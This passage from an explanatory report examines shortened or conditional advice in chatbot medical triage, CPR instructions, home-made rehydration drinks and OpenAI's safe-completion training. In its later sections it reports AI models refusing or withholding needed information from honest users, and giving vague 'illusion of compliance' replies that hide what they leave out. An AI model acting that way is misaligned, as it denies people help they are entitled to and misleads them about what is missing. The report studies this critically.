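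Even perfectly clear advice depends on what the patient does next. Let c be the chance that a patient in danger takes the reading, h the chance that it reveals the danger, and g the chance that the patient then goes to hospital. Let f be the chance that a patient who does not take the reading goes anyway. If everyone with a falsely reassuring reading stays at home, then:

Chance that the patient gets emergency care = c × h × g + (1 − c) × f

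Suppose h is 0.95, g is 0.9, and the phrase "or if you cannot check" raises f from 0.1 to 0.5. These values and the others below are invented.

| Patients | Advice without "or if you cannot check" | Advice with it |
|---|---|---|
| Most can take a reading (c = 0.8) | 70% | 78% |
| Few can take a reading (c = 0.3) | 33% | 61% |

The extra words matter most for people without a meter. Whether either version works better than a plain "go now" depends on how many people would follow that instruction, and none of these studies measured how many would.

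Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test that would settle part of the dispute. Researchers would write the patient's later messages in advance, such as a high ketone reading or "I don't have a meter", and check whether the model then sends the patient to hospital. The first reply would look like sensible questioning if the model reliably did so, but like a dangerous hedge if it kept adding conditions.

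Such a test would not show whether real patients take the reading or come back to the chat. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive either "go now" or the conditional advice and record what they do. They could start with simulated illnesses, since it would be unethical to experiment on people who might have ketoacidosis. Doctors would also have to agree beforehand on whether care later the same day is soon enough, and the scale would need a level for same-day care.

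### Missed psychiatric emergencies

Psychiatric emergencies are a useful comparison because often no blood test or meter reading can show how urgent a case is. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes, with 28 at each of four levels of urgency. An AI model wrote the cases and a psychiatrist checked them. Each message contained all the facts needed to judge the urgency, and the chatbots had to choose a letter and state their confidence.

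The 15 chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending care within 24–48 hours. Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick together made 14 of these errors, and seven chatbots made none.

The chatbots stated high confidence in all 23 errors, but 95.6% of all the ratings were "high". A reader therefore could not use a "high" rating to tell a mistake from a correct answer. The ratings do not show that the chatbots were especially sure of their mistakes.

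As in the asthma case, the chatbots often described the danger correctly and then discounted it. One vignette concerned a person with severe panic disorder who had eaten and drunk too little for five days and could not stay safe without supervision. Seven of the 15 chatbots chose C, typically because the person had no suicide plan, psychosis or obvious medical collapse. In another vignette, rescuers found a confused elderly man with hypothermia and a head injury on a main road at night. Two chatbots recommended immediate hospital care in their written advice but still chose C.

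Missed emergencies were a small minority of the errors, as 763 of the 786 wrong answers recommended care that was too urgent. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to over-triage the most, but this trade-off may be partly avoidable. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency fairly well but set the boundaries between levels too low. When the researchers adjusted those boundaries separately for 13 of the chatbots, average accuracy on newly worded messages rose from 51% to 68%, and none of the 13 missed more emergencies.

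The researchers also asked for one sentence of advice instead of a letter. The chatbots then sent 96.2% of emergencies for immediate care, compared with 94.4% when they answered with a letter. In Fraile Navarro's test, by contrast, free answers had produced many more misses. Scoring may explain part of the difference. Weilnhammer and colleagues told their AI judge to classify each reply by the most urgent action it recommended, while Fraile Navarro's judges disregarded actions that depended on a condition. "Be seen today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" could count as a success under the first rule and a miss under the second. The psychiatric messages also left out nothing important, so the chatbots had less reason to attach conditions.

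### What people did with a chatbot's advice

In all these tests, the researchers scored the advice but not what people did with it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots to members of the public in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial from the University of Oxford. The 1,298 British participants each read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined having those symptoms at home. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

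The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

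People without an assigned chatbot chose a course of action about as well as people with one, and they had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

Some of the loss occurred before the models gave any advice. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the person supplied more later, sometimes because the model asked. A model that answers a partial description without asking for what is missing will often give a partial answer, even if its medical knowledge is extensive.

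Participants also often left out relevant conditions that the models had mentioned. The models mentioned at least one relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, roughly twice the share of participants who listed one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

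The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two of the 30 conversations, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the person gave more details. Some participants steered a conversation away from a mistake. Others judged the advice by how it sounded, including one who said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

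The trial has limits as evidence about emergencies. The participants were not ill, and someone struggling to breathe might read a reply more or less carefully than they did. The three models date from 2024, and users may get better questions from later ones. Bean and colleagues also did not compare conditional advice with plain instructions. But a person who follows conditional advice has to notice the condition, check it and remember what to do, and many participants lost track of simpler information.

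Bean and colleagues then repeated the trial with an AI model simulating each participant. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. Scripted conversations may have the same weakness, because the script has a clear answer to every question, which a real patient may not.

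## Shortened first-aid instructions: chest compressions and home-made rehydration drinks

If people lose track of even simple advice, leaving part of it out may help them act. Two public health practices have tested this idea on a large scale. Emergency dispatchers tell untrained callers to press on the chest of an adult in cardiac arrest and don't mention rescue breaths. In Bangladesh, a campaign against diarrhoea taught millions of families to mix a drink from salt, sugar and water because packets of a more complete formula were hard to distribute.

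### Compressions without breaths

In cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. Standard cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) alternates chest compressions, which keep some blood moving, with mouth-to-mouth breaths, which supply oxygen. Explaining both over the telephone can take 2.4 minutes, according to *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation by chest compression alone or with mouth-to-mouth ventilation* (Hallstrom, Cobb and colleagues, 2000). Their trial randomly assigned callers in Seattle to receive dispatchers' instructions for both or for compressions alone.

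Two larger trials followed in 2010. Rea, Fahrenbruch and colleagues studied adults in London and two counties of Washington State (*CPR with Chest Compression Alone or with Rescue Breathing*, 2010). Leif Svensson and colleagues ran a trial with 1,276 patients across Sweden, according to the blog post *Chest compressions only is at least as good as CPR* (2010). They found no difference in survival after 30 days and concluded that compressions alone should be the preferred method for bystanders because they are easier to learn and perform, as quoted in a news report, Cardiovascular Business' *NEJM*.

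Hüpfl, Selig and Nagele (2010) then pooled the three trials in a meta-analysis for *The Lancet*.

| Study | Patients | Survival, compressions only | Survival, compressions and breaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallstrom and colleagues | 520 | 14.6% | 10.4% |
| Rea and colleagues | 1,941 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Hüpfl and colleagues (three trials pooled) | 3,031 | 14% | 12% |

As NEJM Clinician points out, none of the trials found a significant difference on its own. The pooled difference was 2.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.9), or one extra survivor for every 41 patients. The true figure could be anywhere from one in 20 to one in 1,250, so the benefit may be negligible, and not every pooled analysis has found one. But given these trials, leaving out the breaths is unlikely to reduce survival among adults like those studied.

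Hüpfl and colleagues also pooled seven observational studies, in which 8% of patients survived with either method. BMJ's *Chest-compression-only CPR encouraged for out-of-hospital arrest* (2011) notes that none of these studies examined CPR with a dispatcher's help. Any advantage of compression-only CPR may therefore be limited to bystanders following instructions by telephone.

### Why fewer instructions helped

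Instructions for chest compressions alone were quicker and easier to finish than instructions that also covered rescue breaths. Dispatchers in Seattle delivered the complete short version in 81% of calls, compared with 62% for the longer one. The short version took 1.4 minutes less.

Rea and colleagues listened to recordings of the calls to find out where people got stuck. Bystanders started compressions on 80.5% of patients in the compressions-only group and 72.7% in the other group, where the longer instructions began with two breaths. Of the 960 patients in that second group, 46 had a bystander who heard how to give breaths but went no further, and another 49 had one who gave breaths but never reached the compressions, together about a tenth of the group. Some of these failures may have come from the order of the instructions rather than their length, but the trial did not test a version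 that put compressions first and added breaths later.

The extra people who started compressions probably don't explain the whole difference in survival. If compressions raise a patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points, giving them to another 7.8% of patients would raise overall survival by about 0.8 points, roughly half the difference Rea and colleagues observed. They also found that the advantage of compressions alone was typically larger among patients whose bystanders started compressions. Pausing for breaths interrupts blood flow, and an untrained person's breaths may achieve little.

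A shorter instruction may also make people more willing to help. NEJM Clinician describes a study of 4,068 adults with witnessed cardiac arrests, 72% of whom received no CPR, and suggests that people may not want to give mouth-to-mouth to a stranger. About 5% of patients who received any CPR had a good outcome after 30 days, compared with 2% of those who received none. Rea and colleagues could not measure whether shorter instructions made people more willing to help, because dispatchers enrolled only patients whose callers had already agreed to try CPR.

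### Drowning, children and slow ambulances

When a heart problem causes cardiac arrest, the blood still contains oxygen, so compressions alone can help for several minutes. After drowning or choking, the patient has already run out of oxygen. Many arrests in children also begin with a breathing problem. First-aid guidelines therefore still include rescue breaths for children and people who have drowned.

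The trial by Rea and colleagues excluded anyone under 18 and arrests due to drowning, choking or injury, so it does not show how well compressions alone work for these patients. Its closest evidence comes from adults whose arrest had another non-cardiac cause, such as an overdose. In that group, 5.0% survived with compressions alone and 7.2% with breaths as well. The difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with animal experiments in which breaths helped after respiratory arrests.

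Dispatchers find out what happened before they choose the instructions, so the caller doesn't have to hear or remember these exceptions. The sorting is imperfect. Of the 2,104 patients in the trial who received advanced care from ambulance crews, 57 had an arrest caused by injury or lack of air and 12 were under 18, although dispatchers had tried to exclude both groups.

Rea and colleagues estimated that, of every 1,000 patients, 115 would survive in good neurological condition if every bystander gave compressions and breaths, 144 if every bystander gave compressions alone, and 156 if each patient received the method that suited the cause of the cardiac arrest. The short instruction would account for 29 of the 41 additional survivors, and matching the method to the cause would add the other 12. The estimate is theoretical because it treats differences between subgroups as real, although some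 were not statistically significant.

Compressions alone may also be less suitable when help is slow to arrive. Ambulances took an average of 4 minutes in Hallstrom's trial, according to *Push hard, push fast, if you're downtown*, a review of whether resuscitation guidelines rely too heavily on evidence from cities. In the trial by Rea and colleagues, when someone had witnessed the arrest and the ambulance arrived within six minutes, 29.1% of patients survived with compressions alone and 21.3% with breaths as well. When the ambulance took longer, 13.6% and 14.2% survived. In WashU's *Chest compression-only CPR improves survival in cardiac arrest patients*, Nagele says compressions matter more for the first five to ten minutes, after which breaths may become necessary. Rescuers may also tire without pauses and press less deeply. Rössler, Goschin and colleagues (2020) set out to test this in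 *Providing the best chest compression quality*.

*Dispatcher instructions for bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation and neurologically intact survival* explains that the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation recommends chest compressions without rescue breaths only as a minimum for adults when the bystander has no training. The committee says it gives more weight to starting compressions than to the possible harm of delaying breaths.

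### A recipe from the kitchen

Diarrhoea can kill by draining the body of water and salts. The intestine absorbs sodium and water better when glucose is present, so a drink with the right mix of salts and glucose can replace the losses without a drip. In the 1980s, the World Health Organization's rehydration packets contained sodium, potassium, glucose and a substance to reduce acidity in the blood. One packet mixed into a litre of water made a drink with 90 millimoles of sodium per litre (mmol/L).

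*Evaluation of a Community Based Oral Rehydration Programme in Rural Bangladesh* (Chowdhury, 1986) describes a home-made substitute for rehydration packets, which the Bangladesh Rural Advancement Committee (BRAC), a development charity, had struggled to distribute to villages. BRAC taught mothers to mix a three-finger pinch of salt and some gur, an unrefined brown sugar that also supplies a little potassium, into half a seer (467 ml) of water. A worker visited each household once, showed one woman how to make the drink and then watched her make it. By the end of 1985, BRAC had visited 5 million households.

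In pilot tests, the recipe's pinch of salt in half a seer of water produced about 60 mmol/L of sodium. Chowdhury classed 30 to 99 mmol/L as safe and effective and 120 or more as dangerous, so a second pinch was enough to make the drink dangerous.

Some women mixed up the numbers in the original recipe, using two pinches of salt and one scoop of gur instead of one pinch of salt and two scoops of gur. BRAC replaced the two scoops with one fistful, so women no longer had to remember which ingredient to measure twice.

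Too much salt can cause hypernatraemia, a dangerously high level of sodium in the blood, which draws water out of cells, including those in the brain. *Extreme hypernatremic dehydration due to potential sodium intoxication* (Das, Afroze and colleagues, 2015) defines it as a sodium level of 150 mmol/L or more and calls it one of the most life-threatening complications of childhood diarrhoea. *Use of Only Oral Rehydration Salt Solution for Successful Management* (Chisti, Pietroni and colleagues, 2012) describes the treatment of a four-month-old boy whose level had reached 201 mmol/L. He had seizures during treatment but recovered. These reports show that the condition is serious, but they don't measure how often home-made drinks cause it.

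A drink with too little salt does not poison the child, but it replaces less of what the child has lost, and the family may believe the treatment is working.

### How much salt families used

BRAC and Chowdhury measured the sodium in drinks that women made on request. The table gives the percentage of samples in each range.

| Area and time since the lesson | Under 30 mmol/L | 30–99 | 100–119 | 120 or more |
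|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, one month | 1.2 | 90.3 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| First phase, six months | 0.8 | 89.6 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| First phase, two years | 4.4 | 71.4 | 9.5 | 14.7 |
| Second phase, one month | 0.3 | 86.7 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Second phase, one year | 2.5 | 63.3 | 16.0 | 18.2 |
| Second phase with extra promotion, one year | 1.8 | 50.4 | 22.2 | 25.6 |

The recipe looked safe for the first six months. Two years after the lesson, one sample in seven was dangerous. In the second phase, about one in five or one in four was dangerous after only a year. Extra promotion did not help women remember the recipe. The later sample sizes are fairly small (156 to 179 per area), but the decline is large.

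Women remembered the amount of water much better than the amount of salt. They measured almost everything in seers, so half a seer of water was familiar, whereas the size of a pinch of salt varied. A woman who used the right amount of salt would have had to halve the water to make a dangerous drink, and only one sample contained that little water.

Chowdhury suggests that BRAC expanded too quickly in the second phase and relied on less experienced staff. BRAC had also cut its lesson from ten points to seven because women found some points hard to remember, and the shorter version described the dangers less clearly. The shorter lesson may have contributed to the errors, but BRAC made the cut during the first phase, so it may not explain why the second phase went worse.

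Repeating the lesson might have helped. Chowdhury cites an Egyptian programme that taught mothers once a month and aimed for 40 mmol/L of sodium. The mothers' drinks averaged 59 mmol/L after three lessons and 48 after nine.

Measurements from Nigeria show that the salt itself can also cause errors. *Evaluation of home made salt sugar oral rehydration solution* reports that 60% of 40 mothers mixed the drink accurately and the rest made it too concentrated. The standard local measure held about 20% more salt by weight than the official figure, probably because the researchers used a different type of salt. A family could therefore follow the recipe perfectly and still use more salt than intended.

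During the fieldwork, Chowdhury found no reports of hypernatraemia or of deaths after drinking the mixture. This is somewhat reassuring, but a household survey could easily miss such cases. The survey also could not show how many lives the drink had saved.

### A misunderstood word

BRAC's message also did not make clear to villagers when to use the drink. Workers told families to give it for "diarrhoea", meaning any watery stools. Villagers recognised four illnesses with this symptom and used the word "diarrhoea" only for the most severe, which resembled cholera. Many did not give the drink for the other three because they thought the advice did not apply.

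Families used the drink in only 4% to 10% of all episodes, but in 26% to 52% of those they called "diarrhoea". Because of the misunderstanding, the children who needed the drink most were more likely to get it, but others missed the chance to prevent dehydration early. Chowdhury recommended that workers name each of the four illnesses.

### From recipes to packets

Bangladesh later moved towards packets of ready-made salts. Billah, Raihana and colleagues report in *Bangladesh* (2019) that the home recipe had been hugely successful in raising awareness, but concerns about its safety and reliability prompted the change. The government had distributed packets since 1981, but had too few to reach many rural areas. A non-profit company then sold them through local shops and advertised them nationally. The share of young children with diarrhoea who received the salts rose from 50% in 1993 to 77%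 in 2014.

The recipe probably helped make packets easier to introduce later. Before BRAC's campaign, families commonly withheld food and fluids from a child with diarrhoea, and the home visits helped change that. A 1993 assessment found that 70% of mothers could prepare the drink.

A packet fixes the proportions of salt and sugar, so the family only has to measure the water. Too little water can still make the drink too strong, but water was the ingredient Bangladeshi women had measured well.

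Health programmes also encouraged families to give extra fluids, such as rice water, early in the illness to prevent dehydration. But a better drink doesn't help if it is too much trouble to make. *Oral rehydration therapy* (Chowdhury, Karim and colleagues, 1991) compared the sugar recipe with one based on rice, which 95% of rural homes had. Mothers agreed that the rice drink stopped diarrhoea sooner, but because it took longer to prepare, they used it in 18% of severe watery episodes, compared with 40% for the sugar drink.

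The home recipe remains a fallback. *Enteral Resuscitation*, a review of treating burns where medical supplies are short, gives one for when packets are unavailable: half a teaspoon of salt and six teaspoons of sugar in a litre of water. A teaspoon is a measure the reader can check, unlike a pinch, though household spoons also vary in size.

### Whether the remaining part is safe by itself

A shortened instruction is safe on its own if people who follow it, with the mistakes they are likely to make, still do more good than harm. The two campaigns differ in how well they meet this test and in how their designers checked it.

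| | Compressions without breaths | Home-made drink |
|---|---|---|
| What designers left out | Rescue breaths | The ready-measured packet, and later some of the warning about salt |
| What happens if people act on the rest | Most adults in cardiac arrest benefit | Children benefit if the proportions are right, but too much salt can harm them |
| How researchers tested it | Randomised trials that measured survival | Sodium tests, which looked reassuring for six months |
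| Who applies the exceptions | A dispatcher, during the emergency | A family, from memory |

Someone who remembers only "push on the chest" has kept the most useful part of CPR, but remembering only "salt, sugar and water" leaves out the quantities that make the drink safe. The dispatcher also gives the instruction when it is needed, while a mother might not use the recipe until a year after her only lesson. A test soon after that lesson could not measure what she would remember by then.

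The harm from a mistake also depends on what would happen without help. A person in cardiac arrest will almost certainly die without help, so clumsy compressions can do little further harm. A child with mild diarrhoea will usually recover, so a very salty drink could turn a minor illness into a dangerous one. For a child with cholera who could not get a packet of rehydration salts or reach a clinic, the same recipe may still have been the best choice. Even in the areas with the worst results, about three-quarters of the drinks were below the dangerous salt level.

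## How GPT-5 was trained to give partial answers

OpenAI has trained its models to leave out details that could help someone hurt other people. The company introduced this training method, called safe-completion, with GPT-5 in August 2025. All the GPT-5 models use it, according to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model.

### The trouble with a choice between answering and refusing

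OpenAI had previously trained its models either to answer in full or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how unreliable this could be. In its example, o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, received two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem but refused the slightly more suspicious one in a single sentence. An attacker could therefore get the details by rewording the request, and a fireworks professional could be refused for careless phrasing.

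Requests like these are called dual-use because the same information can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. They are especially common in biology and cybersecurity. If a model can only answer or refuse, its developer must either make it refuse everything on a topic such as virology or risk giving away dangerous details. Safe-completion training focuses mainly on whether the reply is safe, whatever the user seems to intend.

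### Learning from a written policy

The training has two main stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. OpenAI has a written policy for each category of risk, such as illicit behaviour or privacy, and produces the examples in four steps:

1. The researchers add the relevant policy to a user's request, with an instruction to consult it before answering.
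2. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
3. Another model, which also has the policy, checks the answer, and the researchers discard the example if the answer is unsafe.
4. The model in training learns to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone, without the policy text.

Because the reasoning refers to the policy, the model learns to apply the rules without having them in front of it. OpenAI had already used this procedure for o3, but with an instruction to decide whether to comply or refuse. The new instruction offers three kinds of reply:

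- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a high-level answer without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but does not rule it out
- a refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives, if even part of an answer would be unsafe

A high-level answer can be complete. Someone who wants to protect a car from thieves may need only an overview of how thieves work.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, the model refused any request that sought or closely resembled instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy forbids replies that would make a harmful act materially easier, but permits broad summaries, such as an overview of common car-theft methods. If a user clearly states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse to give even information that would otherwise be acceptable.

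### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give the kinds of reply that score well. Two other models score each reply to a safety-related request from 0 to 1. The safety score, s, is 1 if the reply fully complies with the policy, 0 if it breaks the policy severely or clearly, and somewhere between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score, h, is high if the reply does what the user asked. It can also be high if the reply helps indirectly, by offering useful alternatives or explaining a refusal well. The reward, r, is:

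r = h × s

The scores below are invented, for a request where full details could be dangerous.

| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Partial answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The scores are multiplied, so a zero on either one makes the result zero. A refusal with no value to the user therefore scores as low as a completely unsafe answer.

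Under this formula, a partial answer earns more than a full one only when the full answer loses points under the policy, or when the model that scores helpfulness does not detect what is missing. In this example, the full answer would earn the highest reward if its safety score were above 0.6, and on a harmless question it would earn 1.0.

### Safer replies to ambiguous requests

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Two-thirds concerned illicit behaviour, and the rest concerned hate, sexual content or sensitive information. They compared two pairs of models. The models in the first pair differed only in whether safety training taught them to refuse or to give safe completions. The models in the second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking (the reasoning version of GPT-5), also differ in many other ways.

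An AI grader judged whether each reply complied with OpenAI's policy, then rated the safe replies for helpfulness from 1 to 4. In the matched pair of models, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones.

That last gain is partly due to the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, safety education 2, and a helpful alternative 3. A model that replaces bare refusals with advice or alternatives will therefore score higher. The gains for users with legitimate or unclear purposes were much smaller, although the grader tended to label some ambiguous prompts as malicious.

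Human reviewers also compared replies to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without knowing which model had written each reply. They did not see OpenAI's policy, so they used their own judgement about what was safe.

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: share of replies rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Matched pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
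| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: share of replies rated safe | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers also tended to prefer the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. The matched pair is the better evidence because only the safety training differed. It suggests the method made replies considerably more helpful without making them less safe.

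Safe-completion models' unsafe replies tended to be less harmful. Among unsafe replies to 620 biology prompts, an AI grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These two models differ in many ways, so GPT-5's other advances may explain some of the improvement. But unsafe replies also became less harmful in the matched pair.

### Why people prefer a vague answer to a refusal

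The case for high-level answers is strong when a request could lead to misuse, because it is usually unclear who is asking. A high-level answer gives honest users some useful information, and if the risk is higher than it seemed, the answer reveals less than a full one would.

Users also seem to like such answers better than refusals. For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 Americans to rate replies to requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as one for classic jokes. Each participant rated eight replies and was given an imagined motive for each request. There were five kinds of reply: a direct refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal that offered related information, "partial compliance", and a full answer.

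Participants liked full answers best and partial compliance second. Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Whether participants imagined having an innocent or malicious motive made almost no difference, which supports OpenAI's decision to focus on the reply instead of the user's intent.

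*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a paper on classifying refusals, cites an experiment by Wester and colleagues in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or suggested an alternative.

Developers had not been training for this preference. Zheng, Hu and colleagues found that nine models from before GPT-5 used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. They also tested six models that score replies, including five of the kind used in training. These six often ranked partial compliance last, so training with them would tend to discourage it. OpenAI's reward could correct this, because it gives credit for any help that stays within the policy.

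However, Zheng, Hu and colleagues defined the partial compliance that participants liked as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete and never states that it is refusing. They call this an "illusion of compliance". Participants even rated these replies as more transparent than direct refusals. In a medical answer, the same illusion could lead a reader to mistake missing information for a sign that nothing is wrong.

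GPT-5's reply to the fireworks request was more open. In OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, the reply begins by declining to give detailed instructions and explains why. It then refers the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data. A professional who reads it knows what is missing and where to find it. The reply is therefore closer to a refusal with alternatives than to the vague replies in the user study, so the popularity of those vague replies is weak evidence about how people would react to GPT-5's.

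The reward formula does not explicitly require the model to say when it is withholding something, though transparent refusals earn credit in the helpfulness score. OpenAI's written rules for its models cover that disclosure separately.

The user studies also measured opinions rather than actions. Participants' motives were imagined, so they had nothing to lose by overlooking a missing detail. Nahar and colleagues found that participants preferred fabricated answers to refusals, but they did not test partial answers and left the question of how different refusal styles affect people's later behaviour to future research.

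### High-level answers that still gave too much away

An outside test casts doubt on whether leaving out operational detail is enough to prevent misuse. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts. Each set had a harmless, a malicious and a dual-use prompt about the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use prompt. They tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, and used an AI judge to score the replies.

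The models very rarely refused the dual-use prompts outright. The table shows how often the judge considered the other kinds of reply unsafe, averaged across the models.

| Reply to a dual-use prompt | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| High-level answer on the original topic | 58% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 52% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 19% |

High-level answers could still reveal weak points or explain how something works. Replies that turned the request into a safer task did much better. For example, a model asked how people break into online accounts might instead explain how to recover your own account through the provider. This kind of reply can be specific and complete because it answers a safer question.

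Developers can't assume that a vague answer is safe, but the figures don't prove that removing detail is useless. Models may give high-level answers to the riskiest requests, which would make those answers look worse. The judge also disagreed with human raters about harm on dual-use prompts somewhat more than the raters disagreed with one another.

Small changes in wording could still change whether a reply was safe. On average, models replied safely to all five wordings of a dual-use request only 53% of the time. In another 25% of cases, they replied safely to some wordings and unsafely to others. These averages cover models from several companies, so they don't measure how well OpenAI's method works.

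GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 20 models on Uppaal and colleagues' combined measure of safety and helpfulness, but it reached only 0.56 out of 1. When it was shown a prompt it had answered unsafely and asked how to respond, it could often identify that the request called for a limited answer or a refusal, so it had apparently learned the rule but did not always apply it.

### How much an honest user has to ask for

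Withholding detail also keeps useful information from people with good reasons to ask. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, measured this with 398 requests that looked harmful but had an innocent purpose. For each request, they listed the harmless information the user needed, an average of 18 items. They then simulated conversations in which the user explained the purpose or simply objected to the model's reply.

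| Share of the checklist covered | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| First reply, purpose not stated | 31.4% | 37.6% |
| First reply, purpose stated | 63.2% | 72.1% |
| Whole conversation, user explains the purpose | 65.4% | 74.8% |
| Whole conversation, user does not explain it | 42.8% | 48.6% |

Of the 14 models tested, GPT-5-mini gave the most useful first replies, but they covered little more than a third of what the user needed. Both models could clearly have covered more, since their coverage roughly doubled once they were given the user's purpose.

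The first replies from gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, were cautious and covered only 10.5% of the checklist. But when users explained their purpose, its conversations reached the same average harmfulness as GPT-5.4's, 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 or more counts as harmful.

These results support asking about the user's purpose early, but they may make recovery look easier than it is. The simulated users always sent another message, but real users will write again only if they realise that something is missing, and a reply that hides the gap gives them no reason to. The researchers also chose requests that looked harmful, so the figures do not apply to ordinary questions. They counted all kinds of useful information, so a low score does not necessarily mean that an answer left the reader in danger.

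### Health, legal and financial advice

Yuan and colleagues' tests mainly concerned misuse, where leaving out a detail can protect someone other than the user. They measured whether replies complied with OpenAI's policy, how harmful unsafe replies were, and how useful replies seemed, but not whether omissions would mislead an honest reader. A reviewer who compares two replies can tell which seems more helpful without noticing that both lack the same warning.

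In the toothache example, the reward could fail to penalize such an omission. A reply that gives the paracetamol dose but does not mention cold remedies contains no forbidden content, so it could receive a safety score of 1. If the scoring model did not detect the missing warning and gave the reply 0.95 for helpfulness, the total reward would be 0.95, almost as much as for a complete answer, and training would do little to correct the omission. The formula also has no separate term for calibration, which researchers have tried to improve with other rewards.

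An overly strict policy would cause the opposite problem. If it treated a dose limit as restricted content, a complete answer would lose safety points and the model would learn to leave the limit out. The method could work well for health questions if the policy restricted only details that might help someone do harm and the helpfulness score heavily penalised missing warnings. Yuan and colleagues have not shown that either condition holds.

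The same reasoning applies to law and money, where the topic alone doesn't determine how much a model should leave out. A tenant who asks about withholding rent may need to know that skipping the proper steps could lead to eviction. Someone who asks about taking money out of a pension early needs to know about the tax. Leaving out these facts protects nobody. But for dual-use financial questions, such as how banks detect money laundering, a high-level answer may be right.

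*IatroBench* provides some evidence from a later model, GPT-5.2, which it tested on medical cases where safety training was likely to conflict with what the patient needed. The model scored 0.09 out of 3 for harmful statements and 1.13 out of 4 for harmful omissions. Empty replies raised the omission score because each counted as the worst possible omission, and nearly all of them occurred because the model reached the test's length limit. Without them, its omissions were still 0.41 points worse when a patient asked than when a doctor asked about a matching case. This fits the concern that a model can avoid dangerous statements and still leave out too much. But the benchmark did not include a matched model trained to refuse, so it cannot show whether safe-completion training made the omissions better or worse.

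OpenAI's later system cards do not resolve the question either. The main safety measure in the card for GPT-5.6 checks only whether the model produced content that OpenAI prohibits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", which likewise measures whether replies and actions comply with policy. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats. Removing general caveats is an improvement, but the measure does not show whether Astra still includes the specific caveats a reader needs.

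OpenAI tests health answers separately, using benchmarks that give credit for meeting listed criteria. On the version for clinicians' questions, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's health answers seem to have improved, but a score for the whole answer doesn't measure what a reader would do after a reply that left something out.

OpenAI's matched pair of models would be well suited to testing this. Researchers could ask both models health questions that involve an unmentioned danger. They could then compare how safely people act on the replies in a simulation, with and without an added sentence saying what was missing.

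## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules say about hedging

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, tells a model in most cases to admit that it is withholding something. The safe-completion reward does not require this admission. Anthropic published its counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), on 21 January 2026. It describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have.

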